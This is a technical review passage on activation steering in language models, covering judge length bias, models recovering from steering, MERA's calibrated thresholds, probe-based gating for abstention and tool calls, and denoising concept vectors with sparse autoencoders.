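The outcome measures disagreed most sharply when Jisun removed the cognitive direction from every layer of Gemma. GPT-4o's score for cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 points on a 1-to-7 scale. But the replies also shrank from an average of 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o scored longer replies higher, by about 0.0067 points per word. The missing 34 words account for about 0.23 of the 0.40 points. Adjusting for both length and prompt left a drop of 0.13, which wasn't significant.

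The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply and doesn't give longer replies higher scores. Its cognitive score fell by 0.20 on a scale of 0 to 2, and the drop was almost unchanged, at 0.19, after the same adjustment for length. A researcher using only GPT-4o would have concluded that the edit mainly shortened the replies, while one using only the classifier would have concluded that it removed cognitive empathy. The classifier's result deserves more weight because the drop is as large as the natural gap the classifier can detect in Gemma. Adjusting for length is imperfect, however, because the edit itself shortened the replies.

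Before judging the steered texts, six volunteers judged pairs of texts written to differ clearly in warmth. They picked the warmer text in 23 of 42 decisions, which is close to chance. Jisun therefore treats their judgments of the steered texts as uninformative, not as evidence that steering had no effect.

### Recovery while the push continues

Steering can also work at first and then stop working. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical matters while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many separate features. In Llama-3.3-70B, they added the direction at layer 33 of 80 for every new token.

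In one trial, the model was asked about calculating probabilities while being steered towards positions of the human body. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering hadn't changed. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. In four smaller models, the rate of such improvements stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since directions calculated from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%.

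These recoveries are exceptions. McKenzie's group set the steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30. The attempts averaged 26, compared with about 90 without steering. The directions clearly change the text, so a wrong write direction can't explain the recoveries. A faulty judge is also unlikely to explain them, because in 90% to 96% of cases, four other judge models agreed with one another and with the original judge on whether a restart had occurred. Compensation remains the best explanation, and two control experiments help show where it comes from.

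In the first experiment, the group gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer and let it continue. The model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. Under steering, comparable prompts led to restarts in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering. Steering makes restarts less frequent and less successful.

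In the second experiment, the group investigated why the model stays on topic afterwards. They compared three continuations under the same steering in 447 cases and scored their relevance.

| Text before the scored continuation | Relevance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run, same length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from having any on-topic text to continue. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model, and there is some evidence for the latter. Switching off 26 features that respond differently to matching and mismatched answers reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features didn't reduce them. Most recoveries still occurred, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

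The true recovery rate could be higher, because the measure counts only explicit restarts. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also looked for silent recoveries, but it gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 to texts that a person rated 3.3, so they didn't rely on it. The rate also depends on the prompt. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%.

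A probe at layer 33 would miss nearly all of this. Suppose it reads along the steered direction, scaled to length 1. Its reading is u + a, where u is what the earlier layers contribute and a is the push. If u is 1 while the model writes about body positions and 0 after it returns to probability, a push of 10 gives readings of 11 and 10. The reading barely changes even though the text has changed subject. The model compensates after layer 33 or through the tokens it has already written, and neither removes the push from the activation being read.

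A closed loop with a target of 11 would hide the change. When u fell to 0, the controller would raise the push from 10 to 11, so the reading would stay at 11 while the model answered the original question.

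## Does calibration, gating or abstention make up for a faulty reading?

Several steering methods allow for error in the probe by checking how steering affects the model's behaviour and adjusting the settings until the behaviour is right. Similarly, someone whose thermostat reads four degrees too high can set it to 25 to keep the house at 21. But a check covers only the conditions under which it was made. If the thermostat reads too high because the sun shines on it, the same setting will make the house too warm after dark.

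This kind of tuning can correct for a constant bias or a constant error of scale, but not for an error that differs between inputs. Suppose a probe returns 2c + 3, where c is the strength of an unwanted concept, and the operator wants c to be at most 1. The right threshold is 5, and an operator can find it without knowing the formula by trying several thresholds and inspecting the text. For an input with c = 2, the probe returns 7, and an edit that lowers the reading by 2 brings c down to 1. Now suppose a nuisance adds 2 to the reading in some texts. For a text with the nuisance and c = 1, the probe also returns 7, so the controller lowers c to 0 although no correction was needed. Texts with the nuisance need a threshold of 7 and the rest need 5, so no single threshold suits both.

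### MERA: a threshold tested against accuracy

The most developed version of this idea is MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), which Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) designed in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* to make models answer more questions correctly. The concept being steered is the model's own error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label. Each layer has a linear probe w·h that predicts this error from the activation. At every layer and token, if the prediction exceeds a threshold α, MERA applies the minimum-norm correction that lowers it to α. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. For example, if the probe predicts an error of 0.7 and α is 0.4, the edit lowers the prediction to exactly 0.4. One of the paper's formulas for this rule has a sign reversed and, taken literally, would steer only activations whose predicted error is already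 low.

The operator chooses the threshold α on a separate calibration set with known answers. MERA steers the model with each of about ten candidate thresholds and records the change in accuracy. It keeps only the thresholds whose gain exceeds a safety margin and uses the best of these. If none passes, it leaves the model unsteered.

The margin guards against luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by more than b with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2Nb²). With K candidate thresholds, the chance that at least one average misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for b gives

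b = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

For K = 10 thresholds, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000 examples, b is √(7.60/2,000), or about 0.062, so a threshold has to raise accuracy by more than 6.2 percentage points. Testing 100 thresholds instead of 10 would raise this margin only to 7.0 points. The number of examples matters more. Hedström's group had 210 to 250 calibration examples per task, which makes the margin 12 to 13 points.

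However, the proof covers only values between 0 and 1, while the change in correctness on a single question can be −1, 0 or 1. That range is twice as wide, so the margin has to be twice as large, about 12 points for 1,000 examples and 25 points for 250.

### What MERA achieved

The tests covered six small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on five classification and multiple-choice tasks, using two ways of extracting each answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved or, if accuracy fell, the share of the original accuracy lost. MERA improved accuracy in 24 of the 60 results, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it slightly in 2. It helped in 21 of the 36 results on simpler tasks, such as spotting spam, but in only 3 of the 24 on MMLU exam questions.

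Calibration removed the harm from steering with a logistic probe, but also most of the benefit. When Hedström's group steered with the probe's weights at a fixed strength, scores ranged from −1.00 (all accuracy lost) to +0.88. With MERA's threshold and abstention, the same kind of probe scored between 0 and +0.21.

The largest gains may not depend on reading individual inputs. On the spam task, steering raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B from 10.8% to just under 89%. About 86% of the messages belong to one class, so a model would score about 14% by always giving the rarer answer and about 86% by always giving the common one. Steering that only switched the model's default answer would therefore produce a similar gain.

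MERA is clearly safer than a fixed push, but the reported results don't establish its 99% guarantee. On financial sentiment, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B was already 90% accurate, so no threshold could gain more than 10 points. With a margin of 12 points, MERA should have abstained, yet the paper reports a gain of 2 points. A table of raw accuracies also shows losses of up to 4 points where the main table shows no change.

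### What a calibration guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires later inputs to come from the same source as the calibration examples. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates thresholds for tool calls, bounds the loss when they don't. If a threshold keeps the average loss below a limit during calibration, the average loss on new inputs can exceed that limit by up to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. If 20% of new inputs are of a kind that never appeared in calibration, a limit of 5% becomes 25%.

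An average error rate can also hide a badly affected group. If a group makes up 10% of the inputs, half of its inputs could have errors while the overall rate stays at 5%. In MERA, a threshold that fixes 20 of every 100 answers and spoils 5 passes the test comfortably, even if all 5 spoiled answers come from the same kind of question.

Calibrated thresholds do fail in this way. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods that let a model act only when its expected error rate is low enough. On one set of mathematics questions, whose order broke the assumption, a standard method with a 5% error limit reached an error rate of 14.6% and exceeded the limit in all ten runs. MERA's guarantee depends on the same assumption, although this experiment did not involve steering.

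Calibration also needs a trustworthy measure of behaviour. MERA's tasks have known answers, so accuracy is easy to measure. For empathy or toxicity, the operator has to score replies with a classifier or a judge model, and calibration will then select for whatever raises that score. If the judge is biased toward longer replies, as GPT-4o was in Jisun's study, calibration may simply choose the threshold that makes replies longer.

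### Why a good detector can still trigger mostly wrong corrections

A probe can also be used as a gate, to decide whether to steer an input at all. *GAPS* (2026) lists several such methods. Some steer only when an activation aligns with a separate condition direction, and others scale the steering strength by a probe's output.

A gate's usefulness depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases need correction, and the probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It then flags 90 cases that need correction and 495 that don't. Only 15% of the flagged cases need correction, even though a probe with these error rates and normally distributed scores has an AUROC of about 0.98. On a balanced test set, where half the cases need correction, 95% of the cases flagged by the same probe would need it.

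At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the corrections to be right. The gate can still be worth using if a wrong correction does little harm, which in this example means less than 90/495, or 18%, of the good a right one does. A rule like MERA's helps because its push is small for readings just above the threshold.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

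Sadeghi and Becker measured this trade-off on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. They steered models towards replies such as "I don't know", aiming to turn wrong answers into abstentions without losing correct ones.

For each question, the model gave one main answer and five sampled ones. An error counted as uncertain if all six answers were wrong and at most two samples repeated the main answer, and as confident if at least four repeated it. Steering the model along a difference of means on every question raised abstention on confident errors by only 2 to 5 percentage points, far less than on uncertain ones, so the method works mainly where the model's answers already vary.

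The gate was a probe that read the last token of the prompt. It triggered steering if its score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores for questions the model answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that the gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many correct answers. They also tried a gate that used the entropy of the first answer token instead of activations. This entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

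Each cell gives the percentage-point rise in abstention, first on uncertain errors and then on questions the model had answered correctly. For the last column, the researchers steered the model on every question but reduced the steering strength until the model lost as many correct answers as it did with the probe gate.

| Model | Every question | Probe gate | Entropy gate | Every question, weaker push |
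| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 | 24.9 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 12.2 / 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 | 15.0 / 0.6 |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen, and the entropy gate only in Llama. In Llama, the probe gate failed at every threshold the researchers tried, because any threshold loose enough to keep 80% of the gain also lost too many correct answers. Gemma's failure means little, since steering every question lost only 5 correct answers out of 644 and the gate reduced this to 4.

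The last column is more favourable to the probe. At equal cost, the probe gate kept more of the gain than ungated steering in all three models, and about twice as much in Qwen, so gating on an imperfect reading was better than not gating.

Base rates matter here too, because Llama answered 845 questions correctly and made only 180 uncertain errors. Steering every question turned about 80 of these errors into abstentions but lost 63 correct answers. The probe gate converted 52 errors and lost 21 correct answers, while the entropy gate converted 72 and lost 29. For Llama, an operator would probably prefer the entropy gate, which needs no probe.

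The probe may largely predict whether the model will abstain. Its training labels marked questions for which none of the six answers was correct, and the models had abstained on 68% to 92% of those questions. The probe also separated uncertain errors from confident ones no better than the entropy did.

### A gate for unfamiliar inputs

A gate can also check whether an input resembles the texts used for calibration. The gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* measures how far an activation lies from its nearest neighbours in the calibration data and reduces the steering if the distance is large.

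On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a plain difference of means raised the truthfulness score from 43.0% to 61.0% but cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 48.7% to 15.8%. Adding the gate restored mathematics accuracy to 48.9% and lowered truthfulness only to 58.6%. The gate directly addresses the problem of changed texts.

The gate needs calibration too, and its results were sensitive to the distance limit. One version set the limit using activations from questions followed by answers, but applied it at the end of the prompt, before any answer. Setting the limit using activations from the ends of reference prompts removes this mismatch.

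### One instrument for when, another for how

Neither of these gates uses its gating rule to set the direction of the push. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to models that can call external tools, such as a search engine. These models sometimes call a tool when no suitable one exists, and sometimes fail to call one they need.

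One sparse probe detects each of these failures at the end of the prompt, using the activations of feed-forward neurons. The write directions come from a much larger set of neurons. At each layer, the direction is these neurons' average contribution on correct cases minus their average on failures. An earlier attempt to steer through the probe's own most heavily weighted neurons had no more effect than the controls.

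The next table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 177 prompts without a suitable tool and 45 that needed one.

| Condition | Unwanted calls | Correct calls when needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Discourage calls on every prompt | 0.6% | 51.1% |
| Encourage calls on every prompt | 57.6% | 91.1% |
| Steer as the probes indicate | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Steer with a perfect gate | 0.6% | 91.1% |
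| Same amount of steering on shuffled prompts | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Probes' choice of prompts, random directions | 5.6% | 80.0% |

Steering every prompt reduces one kind of failure but increases the other, whereas the probe-based gate reduces both. The gate's mistakes had little effect, since a perfect gate would have prevented only five more unwanted calls. The shuffled condition shows that it matters which prompts are steered. The evidence that the directions themselves matter is weaker in this model, because random directions on the same prompts also removed most of the unwanted calls, but they had no such effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

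Across six models, unwanted tool calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% on average, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Half of the average gain in correct calls comes from Gemma-3-4B, which went from 7.8% to 50.8%. The task suits gating for two reasons. About a quarter of Qwen3-4B's prompts needed correction, so false alarms couldn't far outnumber correct ones, and researchers can check directly whether a model has called a tool.

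Reading the prompt before steering also prevents the push from raising the probes' readings, because the probes are applied to an unedited activation. MERA lacks this protection because it reads each layer after editing the earlier ones.

### Removing noise from the concept vector

The remedies so far work around a faulty reading. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to improve the direction itself. If a sparse autoencoder splits each activation into feature directions dⱼ with strengths aⱼ and a remainder, the difference of means is

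v = Σⱼ (āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻)·dⱼ + difference in average remainders

where āⱼ⁺ and āⱼ⁻ are the average strengths with and without the concept. Zhao's group keeps only the k features with the largest absolute differences and drops the rest from the sum. For a linear probe, they rebuild every activation from the same k features and then train as usual.

The experiments covered six concepts, including refusal and sycophancy, on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 questions per concept. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that a judge model labels as showing the intended behaviour. The table gives the average over the six concepts.

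| Features kept | Difference of means | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (no denoising) | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report that denoising generally helps, but they compare the original vector with the denoised vector at the k that scored best for each concept on the test questions. With the same k for every concept, denoising changed the result for the difference of means by between −0.7 and +3.7 points and made the linear probe worse every time. A single question changes a concept's score by 2 points, so even the improvements are uncertain.

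The selection rule also doesn't separate the concept from nuisance features that vary with it. If the examples of refusal are more formal than the others, a feature for formality will differ strongly between the groups and remain in the vector. The method removes only features that barely distinguish the groups, and averaging over many examples already reduces much of their influence.

### Which faults remain

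The table sets these remedies against the faults described earlier. The entries combine the experiments with the reasoning about constant and varying errors.

| Remedy | Faults it can reduce | Faults it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold calibrated on behaviour | Constant bias or wrong scale | Nuisances, noise in single readings, changed texts |
| Abstention when no threshold helps | Harm from a probe or direction that is useless on average | Harm to a minority of inputs, changed texts |
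| Probe as a gate | Unnecessary pushes on inputs with clearly acceptable readings | False alarms and missed cases, including those a nuisance causes |
| Gate for unfamiliar inputs | Pushes on texts unlike the calibration set | Errors on familiar texts |
| Separate write direction | Pushes that raise the reading more than the concept | Errors about when to steer |
| Denoised concept vector | Small random differences in the direction | Nuisances that differ between the two groups |

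Nuisances are the hardest fault to remove because a calibration set usually contains the same correlations as the probe's training data. If most reviews praise both the food and the service, a threshold can pass a test on the calibration set even though a probe meant to measure service partly measures food. The remedy is to extend Klein's method of selecting probes to steering by calculating the steering effect separately on reviews that praise one and criticize the other. If someone has identified the nuisance, this check can reveal a fault that the overall average would hide.
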